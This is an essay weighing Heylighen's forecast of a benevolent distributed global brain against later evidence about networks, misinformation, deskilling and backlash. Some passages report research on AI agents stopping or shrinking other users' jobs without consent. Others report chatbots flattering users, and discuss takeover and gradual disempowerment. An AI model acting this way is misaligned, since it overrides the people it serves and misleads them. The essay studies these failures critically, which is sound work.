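# Francis Heylighen's "Return to Eden?": the case for a distributed global superintelligence

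## What does the essay claim, and what is a global brain?

"Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to a Global Superintelligence" is an essay by the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen about the long-run effects of the Internet and artificial intelligence on world society. Heylighen drafted it in 2013, and it came out in 2015 in *The End of the Beginning*, a collection edited by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the sociologist Ted Goertzel. Cybernetics is the study of how systems with goals stay on course by counteracting disturbances.

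In the abstract of the draft, reproduced on the P2P Foundation's page *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen argues that technology is driving an explosion in intelligence. He expects the resulting superhuman intelligence to be spread across all the people and artifacts that the Internet connects, rather than held in a single AI system, and to work on every challenge that world society faces. Its abilities would exceed present ones so far that he describes them as practical versions of four attributes of God: omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence. He thinks they are likely to arrive within a few decades and to solve "all our individual and societal problems", which is the return to Eden of the title. He also expects serious disturbances on the way, from cascading failures to a conservative backlash, and proposes precautions against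 them.

This explosion is the Singularity, a predicted point at which technology-driven growth in intelligence makes the future impossible to extrapolate. Mathematicians use the word for a point where an otherwise finite quantity becomes infinite. On the Principia Cybernetica website, Heylighen (1997) says he expects a fundamental transition to a kind of development whose laws nobody can yet guess, rather than an actual infinity.

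In his view, society as a whole would make the transition. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, treats world society as a living system because it is a network that keeps producing its own components. This "global superorganism" has a metabolism and a nervous system, and the global brain is the nervous system. Heylighen, in *The Global Brain*, describes the intelligence of that system as distributed: an ability to solve problems that arises from the coordination of many people and their devices and does not reside in any one of them. In a car factory, for example, no employee can perform every operation needed to make a car. *Non dualism*, a later paper from Heylighen's group, adds that gathering all the employees in one room would not produce a car either. The order in which they take up one another's work is part of the knowledge. The global brain is the same thing at the largest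 scale, the distributed intelligence of all people and machines that the Internet connects, with nobody in charge.

The word "brain" raises the question of whether such a system has a mind. A commenter on *Towards a Global Brain*, the online summary of a talk Heylighen gave at a summer school in 2014, asked whether a collectivity can have a migraine and, if it cannot, in what sense it is a mind (Heylighen, 2014). Heylighen answered that he thinks of a feeling as preparedness for what may come next, combined with a judgment of whether that is good or bad, and that a network could have an equivalent. His example was research by his former student Johan Bollen, in which a positive mood on Twitter predicted rises on the stock exchange. The essay's thesis depends little on this exchange, because a network could solve problems better than any person does without feeling anything.

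### From the learning web to chapter ten

The idea of a global brain is much older than the essay. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces it through authors such as Herbert Spencer, H. G. Wells and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. According to the blog web3.lu (2013), Heylighen and Bollen proposed the first algorithms for making the web collectively intelligent in 1996, and Heylighen and Ben Goertzel founded a discussion group on the global brain the same year. Heylighen and Goertzel, an editor of the 2015 book, had been working on the subject together for almost two decades when it was published.

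Heylighen is a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and research director of its Center Leo Apostel (CLEA). He says on his biography page, *Francis Heylighen*, that his main interest is how complex and intelligent organization originates. According to CLEA's *Global brain and the future information society*, a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation paid for a Global Brain Institute within the center. The institute opened in January 2012 to develop a mathematical theory of how information spreads through such a network.

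The opportunity for the essay came a year later, when Goertzel and Goertzel, in their *Call for Book Chapters*, asked for abstracts by 15 February 2013. They wanted chapters of 3,000 to 6,000 words for general readers, promised peer review, and preferred work on the path to the Singularity over work on the mature technologies at its end. The title of Heylighen's draft from that year had "an Omnipotent Global Intelligence" where the published title has "Global Superintelligence". He announced the book and listed its contents in an e-mail of 25 August 2015, *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*, though he had earlier cited the chapter with the date 2014. The chapter is the tenth of 21 and directly follows "How Will the Artilect War Start?" by Hugo de Garis, who foresees a violent struggle between people who want superintelligent machines and people who want to stop them.

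The essay has a clear forerunner in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, where Heylighen (2002) complained that utopias had gone out of fashion and offered the global brain as a hopeful vision that takes human nature and social complexity into account. His main example was transport. The Brussels public transport company had put a route planner on the web in 2001, and Heylighen imagined adding satellite positioning, automatic payment, and vans that the system would send to waiting passengers. Much of that now exists in navigation and ride-hailing apps. He also dismissed the fear of a high-tech Big Brother because he expected each user's profile to stay on the user's own computer, but the large advertising-funded platforms did not adopt that design.

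Judging by its abstract, the later essay differs from the earlier one in three ways. Heylighen now ties the global brain to the Singularity and expects it within the next few decades. He also claims more for it than he did in 2002, when he wrote that technology alone would not solve all the problems that threaten the planet and that people would still have to agree on policies. Finally, the earlier essay treats hive minds, surveillance and machines that take over mostly as worries to be answered, whereas the later essay's abstract presents different dangers as likely products of the same technology.

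### Why the network should grow more intelligent

Heylighen's reasoning here is evolutionary, and is set out at length in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, his earlier paper on globalization. The argument starts from ephemeralization, Buckminster Fuller's name for doing more and more with less and less matter, energy and time. Whether people compete to sell cars or win converts, those who get more result from the same effort have an advantage, and the others copy them or drop out. The most dramatic figures are for transmitting information. A 10,000-byte letter that took a month to arrive on horseback travelled at about 0.03 bits per second. When Heylighen wrote, fibre-optic cables carried billions of bits per second, an increase of some 100 billion times in 200 years.

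Gains like these lower friction, Heylighen's word for anything that wastes the effect of an action along the way. A good shot can set a dozen hard billiard balls moving one after another, but a ball of soft clay barely moves. A story passed on by word of mouth loses its details after a few tellings, while a forwarded e-mail arrives intact. As friction falls, each person's actions affect more people, farther away.

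People have their own aims, and a resource that one person consumes is no longer available to others. Heylighen calls the result social friction. He argues that this friction creates pressure to reduce it, since people who keep obstructing each other get less done than people who have found a way to avoid it. They usually avoid it through an institution, in the broad sense of agreed rules with some means of enforcing them. For example, priority rules at a narrow crossing prevent deadlock by making drivers wait briefly for their turn.

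Heylighen says such rules need no planner because of stigmergy, which is coordination through the traces that one agent's work leaves for others. An animal crossing a field flattens the grass, the next one follows because walking there is easier, and eventually a path forms that serves the whole herd, though no animal meant to cooperate. Ants similarly mark the way to food with scent. The more often a trail leads to food, the stronger its scent becomes and the more ants follow it. Heylighen says the medium has become a mediator once the trails direct the ants more than any single ant affects the trails.

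Heylighen finds both kinds of trace on the web. PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, ranks existing pages by adding up many people's independent decisions to link to them. Wikipedia produces something new, as one contributor's text prompts the next contributor's correction. He expects the same process, with software that learns from how people use the web, to turn the Internet from a store of information into a system that steers users toward whatever will help them most.

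The early steps of this argument are better supported than the later ones. Anyone can measure the fall in the cost of sending a message. The claim that conflict leads to good institutions describes a tendency at best, with no timetable, and Heylighen conceded that the Internet had grown too fast to develop them, resulting in information overload and cybercrime. He also claims to avoid the Prisoners' Dilemma, the standard puzzle in which each party gains by cheating whatever the other does. He reasons that agents do not compete with their shared medium, so the agents and the medium can easily evolve to support each other. But the agents still compete with each other through the medium. For example, a fishing fleet that holds back leaves more fish for its rivals in the same sea. Heylighen replies that unsustainable arrangements eventually disappear, which is true, but overfishing can end because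 the fishery has collapsed.

*Challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain*, a commentary on Athabasca University's site, praises Heylighen's framework but criticizes his examples. It argues that Wikipedia's editors, unlike termites, work with a design for the whole page in mind, and that a very small group tightly controls Linux, the best-known piece of open-source software. This seems to me a serious objection to the theory, because if it is right, some of the web's best collaborations owe their success to planning and hierarchy, which stigmergy was supposed to make unnecessary.

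Heylighen expects all this soon because the process feeds itself: better media spread inventions faster, and some of the inventions improve the media. To capture the loop he borrows a model of world population from Korotayev and colleagues, in which *N* is population, *T* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, population grows until it reaches *bT*, the number of people that current technology can feed. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more of it to build on and more people to invent things. If population *N* stays roughly at *bT*, the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square reaches infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth never does.

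The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, but it fails after that because families became smaller. Heylighen suggests that the growth has moved from the number of people to their health, education and capacity to innovate. He admits that this "human potential" is hard to quantify, so the close fit applies only to population before 1962. He collects estimated dates for the Singularity that range from 2005 to about 2060, settles on around 2040, and asks readers not to put much weight on it.

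### The model of challenges and links

The institute simulates the argument about useful trails on a computer. The simulation's basic unit is the challenge, any situation in which an agent does better by acting than by doing nothing. Challenges can be positive, like a tasty treat, or negative, like a poisonous snake. Agents can be people, organizations or machines. If an agent cannot fully deal with a challenge, it passes on what remains.

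*Non dualism* gives an example set in an office. John takes a call from a client but recognizes only the general type of request, so he hands it to Ann. Ann sees that the crucial part belongs to Barbara's specialty. Barbara identifies it as a problem for Tom's department, Tom recommends an action, and Jane carries it out. The client is satisfied, although nobody in the office knew the whole route from request to solution. If Ann could not reach Barbara by phone, the request would go no further, even though the office would still have all the necessary knowledge.

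In Heylighen's model, these routes form a network of one-way links, each with a weight. The network learns by increasing a link's weight whenever agents benefit from the challenges that travel along it. This rule developed from his 1996 work with Bollen, which copied Hebb's rule from neuroscience. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. The 1996 version was based on use rather than benefit, so a link between two web pages gained weight when the same user visited both within a short time.

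This illustration uses invented numbers. A building manager can pass each leaking roof job to a roofer, a handyman or a baker. The manager's link to each of them starts with a weight of 0.5. After each job, the weight of the link used changes by 0.1 times the receiver's benefit. The baker's benefit is negative because the baker only loses time. After sending five jobs to each person, the manager distributes later jobs in proportion to the weights.

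| Link to | Benefit per job | Starting weight | Weight after five jobs | Share of later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | +2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | two thirds |
| Handyman | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | one third |
| Baker | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | none |

The average job brings a benefit of 0.5 with equal weights and 1.5 with the new weights. The benefit has tripled, although none of the three has learned a new skill and the manager doesn't need to know anything about roofing.

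A simulation of this kind can test how fast a network improves, which rules for changing the weights work best, and how well the network performs when agents drop out. It gives weaker support to the larger thesis. One commenter on *Towards a Global Brain* thought that the simulation supported "a relatively unproblematic assumption", that coordination brings benefits. It is not very surprising that useful links come to dominate, because the rule rewards them.

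It matters more whose benefit the rule counts. Another commenter asked about spam and false information, which many people also pass on. A reply that appears to be Heylighen's explains that only the receiver's benefit strengthens a link, so people who get nothing from spam will come to trust its sender less. That works for messages the receiver recognizes as worthless, but not for falsehoods the receiver enjoys. The rule also leaves out everyone who is not on the link. Suppose the roofer dumps old tiles in a neighbour's field, and the neighbour loses 4 per job. The weights develop as before and the recorded benefit still triples, but with the neighbour included, the average job goes from a loss of about 0.8 to a loss of about 1.2.

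In what appears to be his reply to a question about needs, Heylighen equates the collective need with the fullest satisfaction of individual needs, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". A critic in the same discussion asked who the global brain would be beneficent to, and objected that values cannot align in every case. The model could take the neighbour into account if it charged the roofer for the damage. Heylighen proposed something similar in 2002, suggesting that governments tax polluting journeys and subsidize cleaner ones so that the system would include the difference in its recommendations. But the correction there comes from a government that has already decided what the damage is worth, and the links cannot learn it from the benefits to the people they connect.

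## How would a global brain meet human needs, and why would it be benevolent?

In the abstract of *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) defines the four divine attributes by how they would serve people. An omniscient network would know everything needed to solve our problems, an omnipresent one would be available anywhere at any time, and an omnipotent one could supply any product or service at almost no cost. An omnibenevolent network would aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The essay's promise depends heavily on benevolence, because a system with only the other three attributes could equally run a police state.

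In a 2014 summary of the essay for HuffPost, Cadell Last lists the technologies that were supposed to produce each attribute. More than a decade later, we can check their progress.

### Knowledge, presence and production

For omniscience, Last lists artificial intelligence, online courses open to anyone, and the semantic web. The semantic web was a plan to label web pages so that software could use their meaning. A page about Brussels would carry a label identifying the city as the capital of Belgium, and a program could combine that fact with others from different pages. Last imagined that everyone would have a lifelong assistant that tracked what they knew and what they needed to learn next.

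People now consult assistants of roughly this kind, but they were built largely without the semantic web. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, explains that today's chatbots learn from huge amounts of text by adjusting their parameters to fit it. Nobody had to label the text by meaning first. This matters for Heylighen's thesis because labelled pages would have left the knowledge with millions of authors, each able to correct their own page, whereas a language model gathers what it has learned into one system, which usually belongs to one company.

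The assistants are also less reliable than the word "omniscience" suggests. Schneider notes that they sometimes invent answers, and that they tend to agree with the user because people rate agreeable answers highly. This habit of agreeing makes them poorly suited to telling people what they need to know. The most capable systems can already do remarkable things, though. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) mention in *Worse Together* that OpenAI used many AI agents working together to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

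For omnipresence, Last lists cloud computing, computers that people wear or carry inside their bodies, and the "Internet of things", meaning ordinary objects with sensors and a network connection. Together they would detect any disturbance, such as a fire, murder or transport disaster, and respond to it or prevent it. Smartphones already provide most of the availability in Heylighen's definition, at least where there is coverage. Prevention is harder to welcome, because a network can prevent murders only by watching the people who might commit them. Schneider points out that sensors that could warn the world of pandemics and natural disasters would also be useful to a surveillance state. The network is also more concentrated than Heylighen's picture implies, since Schneider puts Google's share of search activity at about 92%.

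Omnipotence is the furthest behind. Last expected robots and advanced 3D printers to let people make food, organs, homes and vehicles at home, much as digital technology had transformed books, films and music. But a copy of a film costs almost nothing because it needs hardly any new material, whereas a house needs a lot. In his 2002 essay, Heylighen described production as a path from raw material to finished product, which a network could shorten by matching supply to demand. For example, presses would start printing a novel as soon as booksellers' payment systems registered a surge in sales. This would reduce waste, but materials and energy would still cost money. If a chair costs €100, of which €40 pays for materials and energy and €60 for labour, transport and unsold stock, free robots and perfect coordination would only bring the price down to €40. Lowering it further would require cheaper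 materials and energy, which better communication helps with only indirectly.

In 2013, Heylighen expected these abilities within "the next few decades", a period that hasn't ended yet. His forecast of abundance requires both information and physical goods, and so far it looks good for information but weak for physical goods.

### What people would do in Eden

The abstract describes Eden as "the idyllic state of abundance and peace that supposedly existed before civilization". As "supposedly" indicates, Heylighen uses the garden as an image and makes no claim there about prehistory. The global brain would support people and also challenge them, so that they developed their abilities as far as possible and went on creating new knowledge. He seems to hold the same view now. In the subtitle of "Cultivating the Noosphere", a March 2026 post on his blog, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, he writes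 that people's role in the age of AI is to grow information, not to consume it. "Noosphere" is Teilhard de Chardin's word for the sphere of human thought.

This picture is attractive, partly because it avoids the usual complaint that utopias are boring, but it leaves open who chooses the challenges. In HuffPost, Last suggests that the network may recognize a person's goals better than the person does. That might be true of someone who keeps putting off a course they would enjoy. But a network that can influence what people want could satisfy them either by giving them what they want or by leading them to want what it already provides, and measured satisfaction would rise in both cases.

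### From education and wealth to benevolence

Last calls omnibenevolence the hardest of the promises to justify with mechanisms, and says the case for it has to draw on "extrapolated trends, correlations, and natural philosophy". The trend is that people seem to become less violent and competitive as they grow better educated, richer and more familiar with other cultures. Because the global brain would spread education, wealth and contact between cultures, Last expects it to end murder, war, slavery, prejudice, dictatorship and corruption.

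In 2002, Heylighen had come closer to explaining how a global brain would reduce conflict and repression. He argued that a communication channel open to people of every language and culture would clear up misunderstandings and make it easier to agree on common problems. Free information would make it harder for authoritarian regimes to plan repression or war. Countries that depended on each other would have more to lose by fighting, and a more efficient economy would leave them with fewer scarce resources to fight over.

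Each of these effects is plausible, but together they don't establish the conclusion. Causation could run partly the other way, since peace makes it easier to build schools and get rich. The police can also get information from the channels that inform citizens. Abundance removes only some reasons for conflict, because producing more food doesn't settle who becomes president or which of two nations gets a city they both claim. And even a society with no murders could run on rules that neglect some of its members, so peaceful people don't guarantee a benevolent system. Last concludes that technology can build the global brain but people have to build the "global village", which suggests that benevolence depends more on institutions than on evolution.

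Heylighen also makes an argument that does not depend on people becoming nicer. In the abstract of a talk on the global brain, he says that strengthening useful links leads to ever more synergy and ever less conflict. He calls this scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it as a counterweight to gloomier predictions. However, in a later passage on the godlike abilities that the global brain seems to be developing, he lists omniscience, omnipresence and omnipotence but not omnibenevolence. The omission may mean little, since the passage concerns capabilities and benevolence is an aim. Still, in *Dialogue 11.1* of the 2015 book, a commentator responding to a paper on the subject says that a benevolent global brain is plausible, but that the paper gives no strong argument that it is particularly likely.

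### Do helpful agents make a helpful network?

Experiments with AI agents can now partly test whether education and contact are enough for benevolence. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions such as sending messages or making bookings. The test is only partial because Heylighen's network also includes people. But agents are a useful test case because developers train them to be helpful, they have plenty of knowledge, and they can contact each other instantly. If education and contact were enough, groups of agents should do well.

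Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in which several users draw on one limited resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. The users' requests compete but leave room for compromise. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, serves all the users; in another, each user has their own agent, and these agents work as a team and can communicate. On average, the teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. With the computing budget, teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Agents were also more passive in larger teams. The share of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that did anything at all fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

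Results from the same environment suggest that a system can serve its parts overall without serving every one of them. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If an agent stops one researcher's job, worth 3, to make room for another's, worth 5, the total rises by 2 and the first researcher gets nothing. "The greatest happiness for the greatest number" allows this trade, and may even require it. So a network could pursue Heylighen's aim perfectly and still treat some people badly, unless it also had rules against doing certain things to anyone.

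Heylighen partly foresaw how the group orders and bookings went wrong. He wrote in 2002 that attention would remain scarce however easy information became to obtain. In each scenario, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Sending the request took almost no effort, and it reached the agent that placed the order or booking in 94–99% of completed runs. But that agent had the request in view when it ordered or booked in only 47–67% of them, so sending it often had almost no effect.

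These agents had different users to serve. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, removed that source of conflict by giving a whole team one task. In one test, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each of the other 73 patients, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

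The study compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps, because on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

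Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave a problem to someone else. The programmers' modules could work while the complete system sent sick patients home. Teams tested the complete system less often than the single agent did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they noticed. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. These figures probably make the explanation look more precise than it is. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations. The explanation also fit the news task less well.

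The remedies are awkward for Heylighen because the most reliable one made the team more centralized. It combined a written safety specification with one agent who had the authority to change anyone's code. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work. However, the basic team was not a self-organizing network to begin with, since its programmers had no direct contact with each other.

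Heylighen would probably reply that these teams are too young. In his theory, networks need time to develop institutions by trial and error, whereas the agents in these experiments start each run as strangers. Some of the results support him. When Paliskara and colleagues prevented agents from checking out before they had read their messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the special request in 73% of the runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated. Such a rule is an institution in Heylighen's sense, like a rule about who has priority at a narrow crossing. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that coordinated by stigmergy alone, through shared patient notes and the calendar, succeeded with 81% of urgent patients, compared with 70% for agents that could also message each other. With three extra instructions, the messaging teams reached 95%, above the coordinator's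 84%, although the coordinator's figure comes from runs without those instructions.

The reply includes no evidence that the agents would find such rules themselves. The researchers wrote them after working out what had gone wrong, and the remedies did not transfer well between tasks. Appointing a team leader helped with the computing budget, but letting only a leader check out made almost no difference to the orders and bookings.

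Heylighen answered the fear of a hive mind in 2002 by arguing that the global brain draws its intelligence from the diversity of its members, and that if everybody made the same choices it would be no smarter than a single person. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also supports this principle. In its experiments, groups of nine agents had to spread out their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when every agent was shown the same arbitrary number, and 7.25 when each was shown a different one. Google's Gemini improved by a similar amount, though a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it was shown. The numbers contained no useful information about the jobs, so the benefit came from making the agents differ. This raises a problem for Heylighen's forecast,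 because if a billion people delegate their decisions to copies of a few models, the network will have far fewer points of view than members.

### Megasystems and the power to leave

In the real network, different companies, often competitors, build the agents. Schneider expects their services to combine into "megasystems" that nobody designed as a whole. Each company can test and correct its own chatbot, but none has the authority or ability to control what happens when its product interacts with everyone else's. She compares studying one chatbot to studying one bird to explain a flock. Since one app can belong to several overlapping networks, users and even specialists may be unable to tell which system is influencing them.

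Schneider's evidence for the more alarming version, in which services form warring factions, is thin. She relies on an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which teams of AIs stockpiled objects to gain an advantage, which is an unsurprising strategy in a competitive game. The more modest claim, that tests of single systems don't predict what groups of them will do, has much better support now that Srinivasan and colleagues have found a model with the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Schneider also says that advocates of the older global brain idea, including Heylighen, tended to be utopian because they did not foresee problems such as cyberattacks and social media bubbles. This is a fair criticism of his early work, but less so of "Return to Eden?", which warns of disturbances on the way.

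Heylighen and Schneider disagree more fundamentally about freedom. Heylighen compares the network's rules to the traffic code. He argues that having to drive on one side of the road makes people freer, because otherwise they could hardly drive at all. Schneider points to the cells of a body, which gave up most of their independence when they became parts of an organism. Both comparisons can be apt, but drivers, unlike cells, can vote to change the code or choose not to drive.

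In 2002, Heylighen answered the fear of a machine takeover by arguing that all the people in the global brain control it, and that it would cease to exist if they decided to stop using it. People do have this power collectively, but it gives each individual little protection. As Schneider observes, an employee whose office edits its files in Google Docs cannot really opt out, because the work has to get done. Leaving would be easy if everybody left at once, but they would probably have to use the Internet to organize it.

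The threat to leave also gives people less power if the network no longer needs them. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation, and that this pressure will weaken as AI takes over the work, even if no AI ever seizes power. People in Heylighen's Eden go on creating knowledge, which partly answers this argument. But that would give them bargaining power only for as long as the network could not get the same knowledge more easily without them.

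## What dangers does the essay foresee, and have they appeared?

In one sentence of the abstract, Heylighen names four main dangers on the way to Eden: failures that cascade through a highly connected system, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, a passive way of life that weakens human abilities, and a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast. He does not list an AI that seizes power. He regards all four as side effects of technological innovation, so the progress that is supposed to build the global brain should also make them worse. His other papers explain how most of them could work.

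### Cascading failures

*Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (Heylighen, 2002) argues that lower friction helps unwanted processes as much as wanted ones. Ice lets a skater go faster than a runner, but once someone slips on it, there is little to stop the fall. One example is a Belgian food scandal in which recycled vegetable oil, probably mixed with motor oil, carried dioxin into chicken feed. Shops sold the meat and eggs all over the country before anyone discovered the contamination. The food chain was so efficient that it hardly diluted the dioxin.

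The danger is greater when each step amplifies the one before. Heylighen imagines a computer virus that doubles its reach every day, infecting about a thousand computers in ten days and a million in twenty. He thinks experts could diagnose the problem at a thousand infections and still contain it. On a network ten times as fast, the virus would reach a million computers in two days, before anyone could organize a response.

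A process like this is hard to stop but fairly easy to forecast, because anyone who knows the doubling time can calculate its later growth. Heylighen says that prediction becomes much harder in a network, where effects branch, collide and feed back into their causes. Such a system is non-linear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, he says that even slight non-linearity can make events unpredictable in practice. This is why the abstract rules out predicting the dangers' precise impact.

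Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose that nine other organizations depend on each organization in a network, and that a failure has a 10% chance of bringing down each of the nine. One failure then causes 0.9 further failures on average, and those cause 0.81. If we ignore overlaps, the average total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 failures, so the damage stays local. Now suppose each organization has eleven dependents. One failure causes 1.1 others on average, and the sum grows without limit. About four in five cascades still die out early by chance, but the rest keep growing until too few organizations remain to sustain them. Two extra connections per organization have made a global failure possible, and even someone who knew these numbers couldn't tell in advance which failure would cause it.

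An outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 19–20 October 2025 was a real cascade. According to Amazon's published account, two automated programs that maintained the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia got out of step. One installed an outdated set of addresses, and the other deleted that set because it was old, leaving the database with no address. Engineers fixed this in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database, and by then its backlog was so large that tasks expired before it could finish them. Full recovery took more than fourteen hours, and the outage disrupted apps and websites around the world.

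The engineers cleared the backlog partly by deliberately adding friction: they limited new requests. Heylighen had recommended this kind of remedy in 2002. During the stock-market crash of 1987, trading programs sold shares because prices were falling, which made prices fall further, and he noted that investigators afterwards called for built-in delays. But his theory of ephemeralization explains why such delays are hard to keep. If the most efficient competitor wins, a company that slows itself down for safety will lose customers to one that doesn't, at least until the next outage, so somebody would have to impose the delay on all of them.

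If nobody can predict the disturbances, it is also fair to ask how Heylighen can predict Eden. He could answer that climate scientists can forecast a warmer century without knowing the weather on a particular day. That answer works only if the disturbances leave the long-run trend unchanged, and a large enough cascade might change it.

### Psychological parasites

Heylighen's 2002 paper explains why a network might have many false beliefs that spread like parasites, using people's attention without doing them any good. When publishing was expensive, only messages that somebody considered important got through. Once publishing became cheap, readers had to do this filtering themselves, though they can keep only about seven items in mind at once. They have to ignore most of what reaches them, and they do so haphazardly because they would have to read a message before they could deliberately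 reject it.

Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal later add, in *The Third Story of the Universe* (2024), that simple, emotional and false information spreads more easily. They cite the best-known study of the question, *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018) by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. It followed about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false, shared on Twitter by about three million people between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be shared, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at similar rates, so people were responsible for the difference.

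The study is observational and covers only stories that attracted fact-checkers, and people may share a story without believing it. Still, the finding is a problem for a network that is supposed to learn by strengthening useful links, because users rewarded falsehoods with more attention.

In *Noospheric Consciousness*, Beigi and Heylighen (2021) give a reason why such beliefs also last. They compare ideas that circulate on the web with conscious thoughts in a brain. Ideas that support each other grow stronger as people pass them on, and ideas that don't fit drop out. The resulting set of ideas can be "open", like good science, which keeps absorbing new observations, or "closed", like a conspiracy theory, whose believers reject contrary evidence and invent an explanation for every gap. A sister paper, *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web: Healthy or Toxic?* (2021), describes the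 closed state as an attractor, meaning a state that a system settles into and has trouble leaving.

This account improves on the word "parasite", which suggests an invader. In the 2021 papers, the same process produces both common knowledge and delusions, so shutting it down to remove the delusions would also stop it from producing common knowledge. Beigi and Heylighen expect closed systems to break eventually as contradictions build up, but this can take decades. Their example, the Soviet Union, lasted almost seventy years.

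Experiments suggest that chatbots could make matters worse or better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that eleven AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict made people surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering version more. But in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot arguing from evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Both teams assigned people to conditions at random, so the chatbots' behaviour did cause the changes. Chatbots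 can therefore weaken a closed belief, but people seem to prefer the ones that flatter them.

### Lost skills

The third danger follows from Heylighen's view that people develop by meeting challenges. A network that handles every challenge would leave them with nothing to practise on. He was still writing about the subject in January 2026, when he published a blog post titled "Why Irregular Challenges Make Us Stronger".

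The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

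A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. The doctors had probably got used to waiting for the software to alert them. However, nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI for those months, so the study shows only a correlation. The doctors could have been busier in the later period, or the patients could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The study also does not show whether the skill would return with practice.

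It supports a narrower claim than Heylighen's. These doctors were working hard at a demanding job, not leading passive lives. They may have lost one skill that a machine had started to share. That could be more worrying than the decline he describes, because exercise and hobbies won't prevent it. It would also make cascading failures more harmful, since people who have lost the habit of working without a system are least prepared when it goes down.

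### The backlash

Heylighen has long expected resistance to the global brain. In his 2007 paper on the superorganism, he argued that a connected world needs common rules, and that groups will fight to keep their own because changing an established rule is "difficult, costly and stressful". His example was the European Union, where some countries still refused to join the euro. He thought few countries would leave the international community, because they would lose too many benefits. Nine years later, 52% of British voters chose to leave the EU. Britain stayed in the international community, but the vote showed that people may give up some benefits of integration if they want control badly enough.

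The speed of change adds to the resistance. The 2002 paper cites electric power, which took about twenty years to raise productivity significantly because people and organizations had to learn how to use it. When change outpaces learning, people can lose what Heylighen and colleagues call their sense of coherence, the feeling that the world is comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. In a crisis, they say, people tend to fall back on tribal loyalties and familiar stories, or to long for an earlier age.

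Public opinion on AI fits part of this description. In US polls, many more people say that AI is developing too fast than too slowly, and concern about AI is common among both Democrats and Republicans. "Conservative" is therefore misleading if it refers to the political right. It fits better in the older sense of wanting to preserve what exists, though even that assumes a motive. A person may want slower development to keep a familiar way of life, or to allow better safety tests before the next model comes out. The polls also don't show that the speed of change caused these opinions.

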